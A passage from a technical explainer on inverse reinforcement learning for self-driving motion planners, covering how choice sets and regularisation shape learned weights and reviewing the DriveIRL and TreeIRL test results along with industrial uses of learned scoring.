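Suppose the generator had proposed only A and D. Neither involves any closeness, so the probability of the driver's choice is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−13 × w2)),

and w1 does not appear. Any weight on closeness gives the same likelihood, and the recording teaches the planner nothing about tailgating. In practice, training often adds a small penalty on large weights, which would set w1 to zero. A planner with that objective would tailgate as soon as the generator offered it the chance, because plan C has no delay.

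Ziebart and colleagues also restricted the alternatives. They used more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh and compared each recorded route with "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths" instead of every possible path. This made training faster and limited the number of routes that went in circles. On trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Reasonable alternatives are enough for learning how taxi drivers weigh speed against awkward turns. For a motion planner, the same restriction would leave out most of the plans that the scorer must reject.

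Huang and colleagues generate a wider range of plans by combining ten target speeds, from a standstill to the speed limit, with up to three lanes, for 10 to 30 in total. The generator ignores other vehicles, so some plans can run into them, and training can find a weight for predicted collisions. The recorded motion is not in the set, so the plan that ends closest to it serves as the demonstration. On a road with a limit of 15 m/s, neighbouring target speeds are about 1.7 m/s apart, and training lowers the probability of a plan that differs from the driver's by only that much. Huang and colleagues deliberately used single-class data, training the scorer only on the recording car's motion because it contained no aggressive or unsafe behaviour. The resulting planner came closer to the recorded driving than the other methods they tested.

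Near-duplicate plans also distort the probabilities. If the generator adds two plans almost identical to B, the probability of A at weights (4, 1) falls from 0.45 to 0.21, although the driver's options have hardly changed. *LESS is More* (2020) proposes reducing the weight of plans whose features resemble those of many others, so that a cluster of similar plans doesn't gain probability just by being large.

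The learner may also include plans that the driver never considered, as with plan B earlier. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied this in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, using simulated people who chose routes across grids containing lava. When the person's real options and the learner's assumed options both contained the best route, mistakenly adding alternatives helped about as often as it hurt. The serious errors came when only the assumed options contained the best route, especially if they also left out some of the person's real options. In the worst case, the learner treats the person's choice as the worst available and infers roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

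### Why the scores contain no cut-off

Adding any constant k to every score in a scene multiplies every exponential by exp(k), which then cancels:

exp(score + k) / Σ exp(score + k) = exp(score) / Σ exp(score).

Adding the same constant to the score of every plan in a scene changes no probabilities, so the likelihood can't determine the missing threshold any more than the planner's choice could. Training determines only how plans rank within a scene and how far apart their scores are.

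Setting a threshold on the probabilities doesn't help. If C and D are the only candidates, the weights (4, 1) give tailgating a probability above 0.999. In a scene with a hundred equally good plans, each gets 0.01.

The difference between two plans' scores does not measure how much more dangerous one is than the other. In the formula, doubling every weight has the same effect as assuming that drivers pick the best plan more consistently. A large difference may therefore mean only that drivers consistently choose one of the plans, just as most consistently stay near the centre of the lane.

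### Comparing a plan with small variations of itself

A real car can move in infinitely many ways, so the sum over plans becomes an integral that is usually impossible to compute exactly. One solution is to look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the demonstration. Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, approximate the total reward there by a quadratic function, which turns the integral into a standard one. The log-likelihood of a demonstration becomes

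½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π,

where g is the slope of the total reward as the driver's actions change, H is the matrix of its second derivatives, and d is the number of action values. Near a peak, the first term is negative unless the slope is zero, so it favours rewards that put the demonstration at the top. The second favours steep peaks.

Suppose the driver's only decision is the time gap u, and the reward is −½k(u − u*)², where u* is the preferred gap and k is the steepness. The log-likelihood of a recorded gap is then −½k(u − u*)² + ½ log k, plus a constant. Over many recordings, the best estimate of u* is the average gap, and the best estimate of k is one divided by the variance. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 0.2 s, k is 25; if it is 0.5 s, k is 4. The method thus infers the penalty for tailgating from how closely drivers keep to their usual gap, and extrapolates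 it to gaps that none of them tried.

In this method, the alternatives to a demonstration are the same manoeuvre with slightly more throttle or slightly different steering, and never stopping in the lane. This restriction helps when a driver takes every bend well on a badly chosen route, because a local comparison doesn't count the route against the driving. In a simulated navigation task where the examples were only locally optimal, Levine and Koltun's method found the right behaviour, while the original maximum entropy method did not, however many examples it had.

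They also tested it on people driving a simulated car in three styles. The learned aggressive driver averaged 158.1 km/h, compared with 158.2 km/h for the person. The learned tailgater matched less well, averaging 97.5 km/h compared with 115.3 km/h for the person, but it spent most of its time close behind other cars (111 seconds, compared with 99.5 for the person). The method can therefore reproduce a habit that no planner should have, because the likelihood doesn't depend on whether the demonstrated driving is good. It also needs features that change smoothly, so it is poorly suited to yes-or-no conditions such as whether the car has hit something.

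### Sampling whole plans

A second solution replaces the integral with a sum over sampled plans. *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) generates collision-free paths, smooths them so that a car could follow them, and then tries different speeds along each one. Where the driver could either yield or go first, it samples speeds for both decisions. The demonstration is therefore compared with other manoeuvres as well as with small variations on the same one. To keep clusters of similar plans from dominating the sum, the method divides the range of feature values into bins and resamples until each bin holds roughly the same number of plans.

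Wu and colleagues used recordings of cars at roundabouts. In 113 of them, a car crossed freely, and they used 80 of these for training. In another 233, a car merged while a second car was already in the roundabout, and they used 150 of these for training. They compared four ways of supplying the alternative plans, including guided cost learning, in which a neural network learns to generate them. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted and the real motion. The first figure is for the roads used in training, and the second is for merging on roads with a different layout.

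| Method | Alternatives to the demonstration | Free driving | Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Many sampled plans | 0.21 / 0.74 | 0.066 / 0.072 |
| Levine and Koltun | Small variations of the demonstration | 0.23 / 0.90 | 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Optimised plan | The single best plan under the current weights | 0.29 / 0.89 | 0.14 / 0.17 |
| Guided cost learning | Plans from a learned policy | 3.73 / 46.70 | 1.53 / 4.69 |

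For free driving on familiar roads, sampling was only slightly better than the local method. In merging, where a driver has to choose between yielding and going, it halved the error. It also trained faster on free driving, taking 6 minutes against an hour for the local method and 30 hours for the method that repeatedly solves for the best plan. The figures for guided cost learning are weak evidence about the method, because it had to learn its own features from very few recordings, which Wu and colleagues themselves suggest were too few. They also report that the real motion was most likely under their own objective, but they calculated this using plans from their own sampler, which may have favoured that objective.

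Wu and colleagues admit only safe plans, which builds the drivers' safety limits into the comparison and shrinks the space they have to sample. But this means the training never contrasts safe merging with a collision. After scaling all features to the same range, they found a weight of 1 for acceleration along the road but only 0.007 and 0.022 for the two measures of distance to the other car. The distance weights are more likely to be small because the sampler had already removed the plans in which closeness mattered most than because drivers merging into a roundabout hardly care how close they come to the other car. These weights can rank plans from the same sampler, but they would be unreliable for plans from a generator that proposes collisions.

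### Neural networks as objectives

Most of the methods above for whole plans use a weighted sum of chosen features. Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network that gives a reward to every square of a map. In each round of training, they compute the rewards, work out how often an agent following them would visit each square, and subtract those visits from the expert's. The difference shows where the reward should rise or fall, and backpropagation converts it into changes to the network's parameters.

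A network can represent rules that a linear objective cannot. In one test, each square was randomly red or blue, and the reward was positive if exactly four squares in the surrounding three-by-three block were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. Any single square carries little information about the reward. The network recovered the pattern accurately, while the linear version failed. However, 30% of the actions in the demonstrations were random, so they showed the expert in places that a careful expert would have avoided, and logs of good driving contain far fewer such examples.

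The alternatives here are all possible paths across the map, but only the squares that the expert or the current model visits produce a direct training signal. If the expert never drives on the pavement and the model soon stops doing so, later training adjusts the pavement's reward only through parameters shared with other places. Wulfmeier and colleagues also found that the approach overfitted slightly more than a rival method when they added irrelevant features. It has still been applied to real roads. *Watch This* (2016) uses it to plan paths in cities, and *GoIRL* (2025) uses it to predict the movements of other road users on a grid.

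### When a learned policy supplies the alternatives

A computer can account for every path on a grid but not for every plan in continuous driving, so guided cost learning trains a policy to generate varied plans that the current objective scores highly. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) describes the procedure. Each sampled plan has a weight proportional to exp(score)/q, where q is the probability that the policy would generate it, so plans that the policy produces too often count for less. The resulting estimate becomes erratic if the policy misses plans with high scores, and mixing demonstrations into the sample reduces this problem.

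Finn and colleagues prove that the procedure is equivalent to a type of generative adversarial network, in which a classifier learns to tell real examples from generated ones while a generator learns to fool it. For a given plan, the classifier calculates

D = p̂ / (p̂ + q),

where p̂ = exp(score)/Z is the model's estimate of how often experts choose the plan and Z is the sum or integral over all plans. Training the classifier trains the objective. If experts really choose the plan with probability p, the pressure on its score is

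p × (1 − D) − q × D.

Early in training, the policy drives badly, so the classifier is trained on many obvious contrasts between bad and good driving. As the policy improves, its plans become more like the experts'. Once q equals p for every plan, D is one half everywhere and the pressure is zero. This is the goal of imitation, but for a scorer it means that the later rounds of training compare good driving almost entirely with other good driving. A policy that generated the four motorway plans with the probabilities in the earlier table would tailgate about once in 120 plans and stop in the lane about once in a million. Finn and colleagues mention that robotics researchers usually keep old samples because new ones are expensive to collect. Keeping them would also preserve some of the early bad driving.

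*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) uses an ordinary classifier without the formula for D. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) points out that such a classifier cannot serve as a reward, because after perfect training it outputs 0.5 for everything. The 2017 paper keeps a structured classifier but applies it to single actions. When D reaches one half, the learned score equals the logarithm of the expert's probability of taking the action, so the objective remains even though the training signal has disappeared. But that score describes the expert's habits in the training environment, and it may fail if the environment changes.

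To separate goals from habits, Fu and colleagues let the reward depend only on the current state and add a second network to absorb any potential shaping. They prove that this recovers the true reward up to a constant if the environment is deterministic, the true reward also depends only on the state, and the possible moves between states are varied enough. *Energy-Based Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that the single-action classifier never separates Z from the score, so in general it only approximates the expert's objective. Even when the proof's conditions hold, the constant is unknown, so the objective has no cut-off.

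## Learned scoring in cars on public roads

A scorer learned by maximum entropy IRL has no cut-off, so engineers who put one in a real car need another way to keep it from selecting dangerous plans. Motional, a driverless-car company owned by Hyundai, has published detailed accounts of two planners meant to prevent this, DriveIRL and TreeIRL. Both have controlled cars in Las Vegas with a safety driver at the wheel. In each planner, hand-written code generates the plans, and a neural network trained on human driving selects one.

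### DriveIRL's generator and scorer

Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained the planner DriveIRL on 182,032 recordings of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in all, from the centre of Las Vegas. The version published a year later, *DriveIRL* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2023), states that no earlier publication had reported an IRL-based planner controlling a real car in heavy city traffic. The team mainly wanted it to follow other traffic at a sensible speed and distance, so they removed recordings in which the driver changed lane. In about 29% of the remaining recordings, the car never moved.

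At each planning step, the generator produces 50 to 150 plans. Each plan holds a constant acceleration along the route, between hard braking at 5 m/s² and speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car has drifted, the plan returns it to the lane centre along a smooth curve. Every plan follows the road and is physically possible, so the scorer doesn't have to learn either requirement from the recordings.

The scorer works from six features of each plan:

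- how soon the car would hit another road user, up to a limit of 4 seconds;
- the distance to the vehicle ahead and the speeds of both;
- the highest jerk;
- the highest sideways acceleration;
- how the plan continues the car's motion over the past second;
- the car's speed relative to the limit.

A network with about 88,700 parameters converts each feature into a number between −1 and 1, taking the other features into account. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the numbers are bounded, even the certainty of a collision can lower a plan's score by only a limited amount, and good values for comfort and speed could in principle outweigh it.

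Training maximises the probability of the plan that represents the human's choice, using focal loss, which multiplies each scene's contribution by (1 − P)², where P is the probability the model already gives that plan. A scene with P = 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual contribution, and one with P = 0.1 keeps 81%, so thousands of easy scenes, such as waiting in a queue, don't dominate training. But training no longer stops where the model's average features match the human's, so the model's probabilities are less reliable estimates of how often people choose each plan.

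### What the safety filter removes

Before scoring, DriveIRL can pass the plans through a safety filter. The filter keeps the first second of each plan and replaces the rest with firm braking that builds gradually to 2.5 m/s². It assumes all other vehicles brake hard, at 3.5 m/s², and discards the plan if the car would come within 1.5 m of the vehicle ahead. If a plan passes, the car can follow it for one second and still have room to stop, and by then the planner will have checked new plans. This guarantee depends on the filter's assumptions, so it could fail if a vehicle cut in suddenly or the one ahead braked harder than 3.5 m/s².

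Suppose both cars are travelling steadily at 14 m/s and the one ahead starts to brake at once. By these numbers, the following car needs a gap of about 32 m, or 2.3 seconds. In the motorway example, the filter would reject plan C, which tailgates, but it would also reject plan B, even though a gap of 1.8 seconds is acceptable. It would pass plan D, because stopping in a live lane doesn't bring the car close to anything in front.

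The filter can be stricter than the drivers whose recordings trained the scorer, because it adds a limit that the demonstrations don't contain. In 6.2% of the recordings, the driver's time gap to the vehicle ahead fell below 1.7 seconds. The filter would not allow a gap that short at any steady speed unless the vehicle ahead was going faster.

Engineers can also train the filter. *CIMRL* (Booher, Rohanimanesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner from the robotics company Nuro that drops plans when learned estimates of their risk are too high. If every plan fails, a separate recovery policy takes over. A hand-written filter also needs a fallback, because a generator with a fixed list of accelerations may propose no plan that passes.

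### Which plan stands for the human's choice

The recorded motion is not among the generated plans, so training needs a substitute for it. Phan-Minh and colleagues remove plans that might be unsafe, then use the remaining plan with the smallest average distance from the human path. Without the first step, the nearest plan could be dangerous even when the human drove safely. For example, if a driver stops 2 m behind a queue, the nearest plan may stop 2.5 m further on and collide with the last car. Training would then raise that plan's score as if a good driver had chosen it.

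Phan-Minh and colleagues measured the effect of this and other choices by retraining the planner with one element changed at a time. They tested each version in closed loop, apparently without the safety filter, on 1,000 ten-second scenes in which other road users moved as recorded. The collision rate in the table is the share of scenes in which the car hit a vehicle in front, and the tailgating rate is the share in which it came within 1.5 m of one. The last column gives the car's distance from the human driver's path in metres, with a penalty for pointing in a different direction.

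| Version of DriveIRL | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.840 | 2.290 |
| Possibly unsafe targets allowed | 0.036 | 0.049 | 0.823 | 2.518 |
| Raw human path as target | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.553 | 2.870 |
| No time to collision | 0.055 | 0.070 | 0.790 | 2.679 |
| No maximum jerk | 0.001 | 0.029 | 0.825 | 2.201 |
| No past motion | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.697 | 2.905 |

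Allowing unsafe targets raised the number of scenes with a collision from about 1 to 36. Removing time to collision from the features raised it to 55. These increases are much too large to be chance, unlike the difference between one collision and five. The scorer's safety therefore depends heavily on engineers' decisions. From the same recordings, it learned much less about avoiding collisions when some of its targets were unsafe or when it had no direct measure of collisions.

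The raw human path was a poor target because, as Phan-Minh and colleagues point out, it differs in kind from the generated plans and isn't available when the car is driving. A real driver's motion has small irregularities that plans with constant acceleration lack. The scorer can therefore raise the probability of the human path by learning to recognise recorded motion, which doesn't help it choose between generated plans. Comfort fell the most, from 0.840 to 0.553.

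The collision check also adds information that is not in the demonstrations, because it rules out certain plans as correct however close they are to what the human did. It appears to affect only which plan can be the target and to leave the rejected plans in the comparison as alternatives. The check is a limited version of what simulator-labelled scorers do for every plan.

A separate test on six-second scenes shows how much the generator limits the result. Human driving had a comfort score of 0.962, the candidate plans nearest to it scored 0.880, and the plans that DriveIRL chose scored 0.851. Better scoring alone could therefore have recovered only about a quarter of the lost comfort, because the rest was due to the available plans. The scorer mattered more for distance from the human path, which averaged 0.31 m for the nearest candidates and 1.22 m for the chosen plans.

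### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

On 3,000 further simulated scenes, the safety filter reduced the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006. It also slightly reduced comfort, from 0.830 to 0.815, and progress, from 0.986 to 0.971.

Phan-Minh and colleagues then drove the car on the busy Las Vegas Strip. Without the filter, it stayed in autonomous mode for 8.8 of 11 miles. The safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. The test rules required the other takeovers, which were for situations the planner was not designed for, such as construction zones, bus stops and yielding to emergency vehicles. With the filter, the car stayed in autonomous mode for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the rules required all the takeovers.

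About 80% of the miles were autonomous in both cases, but that share depends mostly on how much of the route required a takeover. The number of takeovers for undesired behaviour is a better comparison. There were two in one case and none in the other, a difference that could easily be chance over so few miles. The drives showed that a learned scorer could handle heavy traffic and aggressive cut-ins for several miles, but how often it would fail remained unclear until Motional tested a later version over a longer distance.

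### How TreeIRL finds its plans

DriveIRL generates plans from a fixed list of accelerations, so many of them are wrong for any given scene. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TreeIRL*, found that sometimes all the plans were unsuitable, and that the safety filter might then reject every one. They replaced the generator with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates sequences of actions and uses most of its computation on the promising ones.

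The search controls only the car's speed along the centre of its lane. It covers the next 8 seconds and chooses one of five levels of jerk, from −2 to 2 m/s³, every half second. These 16 choices allow about 150 billion possible sequences, of which the search explores a tiny part in 400 rounds. In each round, it follows actions that have done well or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new situation. It then estimates the rest of the trip with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a standard formula for following another car, and uses the result to update the value of each action it followed. After the last round, it extends up to 100 of the most visited branches into full plans.

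A hand-written function scores the branches, penalising jerk, acceleration, driving below the speed limit, getting too close to the vehicle ahead and collisions. The collision penalty is 10 times the square of the difference in speed, while the penalty for driving slowly is 0.1 times the shortfall in speed. Hitting a vehicle at a relative speed of 5 m/s therefore adds a penalty of 250 points per time step, compared with 0.5 points for driving 5 m/s below the limit. A system could not have learned this 500-to-1 ratio from recordings of careful drivers, because they hardly ever collide.

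The learned scorer then picks the most human-like of the remaining plans. Tomov and colleagues trained it on 1,360 hours of expert driving, with the same focal loss and a similar rule for targets, in which the target is the candidate nearest the human path in position and speed, excluding any that would hit another road user in the recording. For TreeIRL, they gave more weight to the first moments of each plan, partly because drivers often respond to events nobody could have predicted. For example, a driver waiting at a red light may set off four seconds later because the light has changed, and a scorer trained to match that start closely could learn to expect a green light without any sign of one. They also weighted differences in speed five times as heavily as usual, to match how people follow other vehicles.

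### What the filter, the search and the scorer each add

Tomov and colleagues compared TreeIRL with several other planners in nuPlan, on 7,051 scenes from about 40 hours of driving in Las Vegas. They then tested the four most promising on public roads. "Search alone" is the tree search without the learned scorer, so the car follows the plan the search ranks highest. The two versions of DriveIRL use a newer generator and network than the 2022 planner, so these tests do not directly repeat the earlier ones.

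| Measure | Search alone | DriveIRL | DriveIRL with filter | TreeIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from human path, all simulated scenes (m) | 3.82 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.75 |
| Collision rate, 134 difficult simulated cut-ins | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Autonomous miles on public roads | 115.8 | 64.3 | 87.9 | 268.4 |
| Miles per safety takeover | 7.68 | 1.43 | 6.76 | 17.89 |
| Miles per report of slow driving | none in 115.8 | 5.85 | 2.84 | 134.2 |
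| Miles per report of discomfort | 1.40 | 1.74 | 1.05 | 2.42 |

Adding the filter to DriveIRL cut collisions in the difficult cut-ins by about half and safety takeovers on the road by almost 80%. But reports of slow driving became twice as frequent, and reports of discomfort about two-thirds more frequent. Tomov and colleagues suggest that once the filter has removed the plans that look dangerous, the rest may be too similar to include a comfortable one that makes progress.

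TreeIRL had fewer safety takeovers than filtered DriveIRL and was not as slow. Tomov and colleagues describe it as about two orders of magnitude safer on the road than unfiltered DriveIRL. That is accurate for failures to keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, which occurred every 2.57 miles with unfiltered DriveIRL and not at all in 268.4 miles with TreeIRL. For safety takeovers of all kinds, the improvement was about 12.5-fold. TreeIRL still had 15 safety takeovers, four involving traffic lights.

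Both designs relied heavily on parts specified by engineers (the filter, the search cost and the rule for choosing targets) to separate safe plans from unsafe ones. Tomov and colleagues write that search is meant to provide safety and progress, and the learned scorer comfort. The scorer clearly improved comfort, as reports of jerky driving fell from one every 2.83 miles with search alone to one every 13.42 miles with TreeIRL.

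The scorer also seems to have improved safety. Collisions in the difficult cut-ins fell from 0.31 to 0.19, and takeovers per mile fell by more than half. One likely reason is that the search uses a single forecast of what other vehicles will do, while the scorer learned from many recordings of how people respond when a vehicle cuts in. But the scorer's training also excluded targets that collided with the recorded traffic, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the demonstrations.

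The road figures have some weaknesses as a comparison. Safety drivers decided when to take over, and later simulations showed that many of the situations would not have led to a collision. Tomov and colleagues also chose whichever of two control systems suited each planner, so the planners used different software to turn their plans into steering and braking. They also note that sudden braking during a takeover can count against a planner's comfort. They report that TreeIRL did best on every road measure, but DriveIRL did better on mild braking when a classifier judged it from the car's motion, with one event in 64.3 miles against one every 15.79 miles for TreeIRL.

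TreeIRL controlled only the car's speed, so it never had to decide whether to change lane or steer round an obstacle. The tests therefore provide good evidence about braking and accelerating within a lane, but very little about whether a scorer learned from demonstrations can choose between manoeuvres that take different paths. Tomov and colleagues expect that searching over steering as well would take too many rounds with the current method.

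### Why a closer match can be less safe

The tests of DriveIRL and TreeIRL show why it can be misleading to judge planners by their distance from the human path, as is often done. In the 3,000 scenes used to test DriveIRL, Phan-Minh and colleagues included two very simple planners. One kept a constant speed, whatever was ahead, and the other used the IDM formula to keep a safe gap. The constant-speed planner stayed closer to the human path, at 3.96 m against 4.48 m, but it hit a vehicle in front in 16.1% of scenes, compared with 0.5% for the IDM planner.

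Distance from the human driver's recorded position counts errors in both directions equally, even when only one is dangerous. If the human stops 2 m behind a queue, a car that goes 2.5 m too far hits the queue, yet its error is smaller than that of a car that stops 3 m further back. A car that sets off one second late at a green light may end up 10 m behind the recorded position without endangering anyone. The average also covers the whole trip, including the time before the human brakes, when a constant speed matches human driving well.

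More careful planners can also get closer to the human path while becoming less safe. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed maximum jerk from DriveIRL's features, its average distance from the human path fell from 2.290 m to 2.201 m, but its tailgating rate nearly doubled. They reasonably consider the difference in distance too small to matter, but a developer who selected planners by distance alone would have chosen the version that tailgated more.

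Training only from positions that the human occupied had a similar effect. DriveIRL normally shifts the car's starting position and speed at random during training, so that the scorer learns from situations where the car has drifted from the recording. Without these shifts, the average distance was almost identical, at 2.289 m, and so did not reflect the rise in the tailgating rate from 0.015 to 0.055.

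In Tomov and colleagues' main simulation, DriveIRL stayed closest to the human path of all seven planners, but it had the most frequent safety takeovers of the four they drove on the road. Ordinary collision rates in simulation did little to predict this, because all four had a rate of 0.01 after rounding. Most scenes were too easy to reveal differences between the planners, and the difference between filtered and unfiltered DriveIRL appeared only when the test concentrated on difficult cut-ins.

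In those cut-ins, distance was more informative. Filtered DriveIRL had the smallest distance, at 3.30 m, and the lowest collision rate. When a vehicle cuts in, a good driver usually has to brake, so failing to match the human is more likely to be dangerous. Distance can therefore help judge a planner when there is little choice about what to do, but it is much less useful when several plans are acceptable.

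Closed-loop tests have their own errors. The other vehicles in these simulations replayed their recorded motion, so one could hit the tested car from behind if the car drove slightly slower than the human had. Tomov and colleagues mostly treat such rear collisions as a sign of slow driving rather than danger. In the earlier tests of DriveIRL, the car also jumped exactly to each planned position, which exaggerated its jerk. Closed-loop tests can still show when a small difference from the human's driving leads to a collision, which an average distance cannot show.

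### Learned scorers in commercial vehicles

Motional began carrying Uber passengers in fully driverless cars in Las Vegas in December 2026 (Broderick, *Uber, Motional launch fully driverless robotaxi service in Las Vegas*, 2026). Its earlier cars on Uber had human safety monitors (TechSpot, *Robotaxi race heats up in Las Vegas as Hyundai and Uber enter*, 2026). It is unclear whether the driverless cars use a scorer descended from DriveIRL or TreeIRL. Motional's descriptions of its newer software suggest that the cars don't rely on demonstrations of good driving alone.

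Hu (2025), in *Technical Speaking*, describes a Motional planner that still generates and ranks plans, but a learned model now proposes some of them. Engineers train the ranking model for safety and comfort as well as similarity to human driving. They also train the planner in simulation, with explicit rewards for safety, comfort and obeying traffic rules. Later that year, Major (2025), in *How Motional is Accelerating Scale, Affordability and Safety with Large Driving Models*, reported that the company was already road-testing a new system built around larger AI models.

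Other companies also combine learned driving with explicit checks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large learned model whose outputs include recognisable objects and road layouts, which other software can use to check safety while the car drives. GM's *Compound AI* describes adding constraints, basic physics and traffic rules to a system that otherwise learns end to end. Neither description shows that the company uses a scorer learned by IRL.

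The clearest industrial example is Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) explains that Aurora's planner proposes many possible behaviours and ranks them with a reward learned from expert driving through maximum entropy IRL and a related method. Aurora's *AI Transparency* (2024) says that the company had been using its general approach on the road for years. Both show that learned rewards have reached an industrial driving system, but neither includes test results comparable to Motional's or establishes what Aurora's trucks use in 2026.

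Aurora's engineers supplement the learned reward with requirements they write directly into the system, such as staying on the road and stopping at red lights. Bagnell argues that these requirements are especially useful for rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way down a motorway, because expert drivers may never have faced one and may also make mistakes. Where demonstrations are missing or give too little information, Aurora also uses labels that people have given to simulated situations.

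## Constraining the weights of a learned objective

The safety filter in DriveIRL and the hand-written search in TreeIRL limit the effect of a learned scorer without changing its objective. Engineers can also restrict the objective during training through regularisation, which uses penalties or restrictions to favour some objectives over others that fit the demonstrations equally well. Maximum entropy IRL usually needs regularisation because it often has no finite solution for the weights when it learns from good driving alone.

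### Weights that grow without limit

In the motorway example, let the weights on closeness and delay be t × (10, 1), where t is any positive number. The driver's plan A then costs 2t, plan B costs 3t, and C and D cost 15t each, so

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ + 2e⁻¹³ᵗ).

This is 0.73 at t = 1 and 0.99 at t = 5, and approaches 1 as t grows. Increasing t always improves the likelihood, so there is no best value, and the final weights depend on when training stops.

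This growth doesn't by itself change how a planner drives, since the same plan has the lowest cost with weights of (10, 1) as with (50, 5). But it does change the effect of any fixed-size term that engineers add to the learned cost. If they add 100 points for a predicted collision, that penalty outweighs up to 100 m/s of delay with weights of (10, 1), but only 20 m/s with (50, 5).

More recordings of good driving don't solve the problem. If good drivers follow A in 70% of such scenes and B in 30%, the weights (9.24, 1) reproduce those shares almost exactly. But because nobody follows C or D, training can still improve the likelihood a little by raising both weights while preserving the gap between A and B. The weights again grow without limit, and their ratio approaches 5, at which the planner prefers tailgating to stopping.

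### What a penalty on size decides

The usual remedy is to subtract a multiple of the squared weights and maximise

log P(A) − λ(w1² + w2²),

where the designer chooses λ. The likelihood gains less and less as the weights grow, while the penalty rises faster and faster, so the best weights are finite. For the single recording of A, they are:

| λ | Best weights (w1, w2) | Ratio | P(A) | Choice between C and D |
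|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (1.2, 0.17) | 7 | 0.44 | C, tailgating |
| 0.01 | (3.8, 0.24) | 16 | 0.61 | D, stopping |
| 0.001 | (11.8, 0.35) | 34 | 0.87 | D, stopping |

A scores best under all three pairs. The penalty was meant only to fix the scale, but it also changed the ratio, which changed what the planner chooses when A and B are unavailable. The ratio also depends on the units. At λ = 0.1, measuring closeness in tenths of a second raises the ratio from 7 to about 37 in the original units, so the planner stops instead of tailgating.

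A penalty on the size of the weights is useful only if something else separates the demonstration's score from those of the alternatives. If the only requirement is that A scores at least as well as the other plans, the smallest weights that meet it are (0, 0), which give every plan zero reward. In the formula above, the likelihood provides the separation. Older methods use a margin, a minimum lead that the demonstration must have over its alternatives.

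### Margins between the expert and the alternatives

Ng and Russell used a margin in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Among the rewards that fit the expert, their method chooses the one that maximises

Σ (value of the expert's action − value of the next best action) − λ Σ |R(s)|,

with both sums over all states. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add another necessary part, a maximum size for each reward, without which the margin could grow for ever.

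In the earlier example of a car that is either moving or stopped, the margin in each state is R(moving) − R(stopped). If no reward may exceed 1 in size, the method maximises

2(R(moving) − R(stopped)) − λ(|R(moving)| + |R(stopped)|).

For any λ below 2, the learned reward is 1 for moving and −1 for stopped. For any λ above 2, the penalty is too strong and both rewards return to zero. The expert's behaviour determines only which state gets the higher reward, while the designer's limit sets the size of the rewards. According to The Gradient, when there are more states, the absolute-value penalty favours rewards that are zero in all but a few of them. That suits a task with one destination better than driving, where comfort and distance matter all the time.

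Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit the weights instead of the rewards. They look for the weights that give the expert the largest lead, t, over every policy found so far:

maximise t, subject to w·μ(expert) ≥ w·μ(policy) + t for each policy, and ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1.

Here μ contains a policy's expected features, added up over time with discounting, and ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. The algorithm computes the best policy for these weights, adds it to the list of policies and repeats until the lead is no more than a small number, ε. Without the limit on w, doubling the weights would double the lead.

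The limit also extends the earlier result from policies that match the expert's average features exactly to policies that nearly match them. If a policy's average features are within ε of the expert's, its total reward is also within ε of the expert's, for any weights that respect the limit. Abbeel and Ng therefore don't need to recover the true reward, and they note that their algorithm may not do so. Their guarantee is useful to someone who wants a policy, but it doesn't cover how a scorer would rank the plans that the expert rejected.

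Applying the same rule directly to the four plans gives a ratio of 70, at which A leads both B and D by 0.19 points. The planner would rank stopping in a live lane above driving at the limit with a gap 0.22 s too short. The rule requires the same lead over every alternative, so it puts B, which is good driving, as far below A as D is.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, address this by learning costs under which the planner's best behaviour matches the expert's. In this method, the required lead grows with how much a plan differs from the demonstration, which Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues (2006), in *Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning*, call a "loss-scaled margin":

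cost of the other plan ≥ cost of the demonstration + difference between them.

The designer decides how to measure the difference. If the measure is speed, B must be penalised at least 1 point more than A, C at least 2 and D at least 13. The smallest weights that satisfy all three conditions are (10, 1), so the ratio falls from 70 to 10. At that ratio C and D tie, although one is a familiar bad habit and the other could cause a pile-up. The margins depend on how much the driving differs from the good driver's, rather than on how dangerous it is. Tailgating at the limit needs only a small margin here because its speed is close to the good driver's.

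### Signs and fixed weights

Sometimes engineers know the direction of a preference but not its strength. Suppose the generator had proposed only A and B. The weights (0, −1), which reward delay, would fit, because A would cost −2 and B −1. A planner with those weights would stop as soon as the generator proposed plan D, which would cost −15. Requiring both weights to be zero or more excludes such objectives but still allows (0, 0) and (1, 0), so a sign constraint needs to be combined with a margin or a likelihood.

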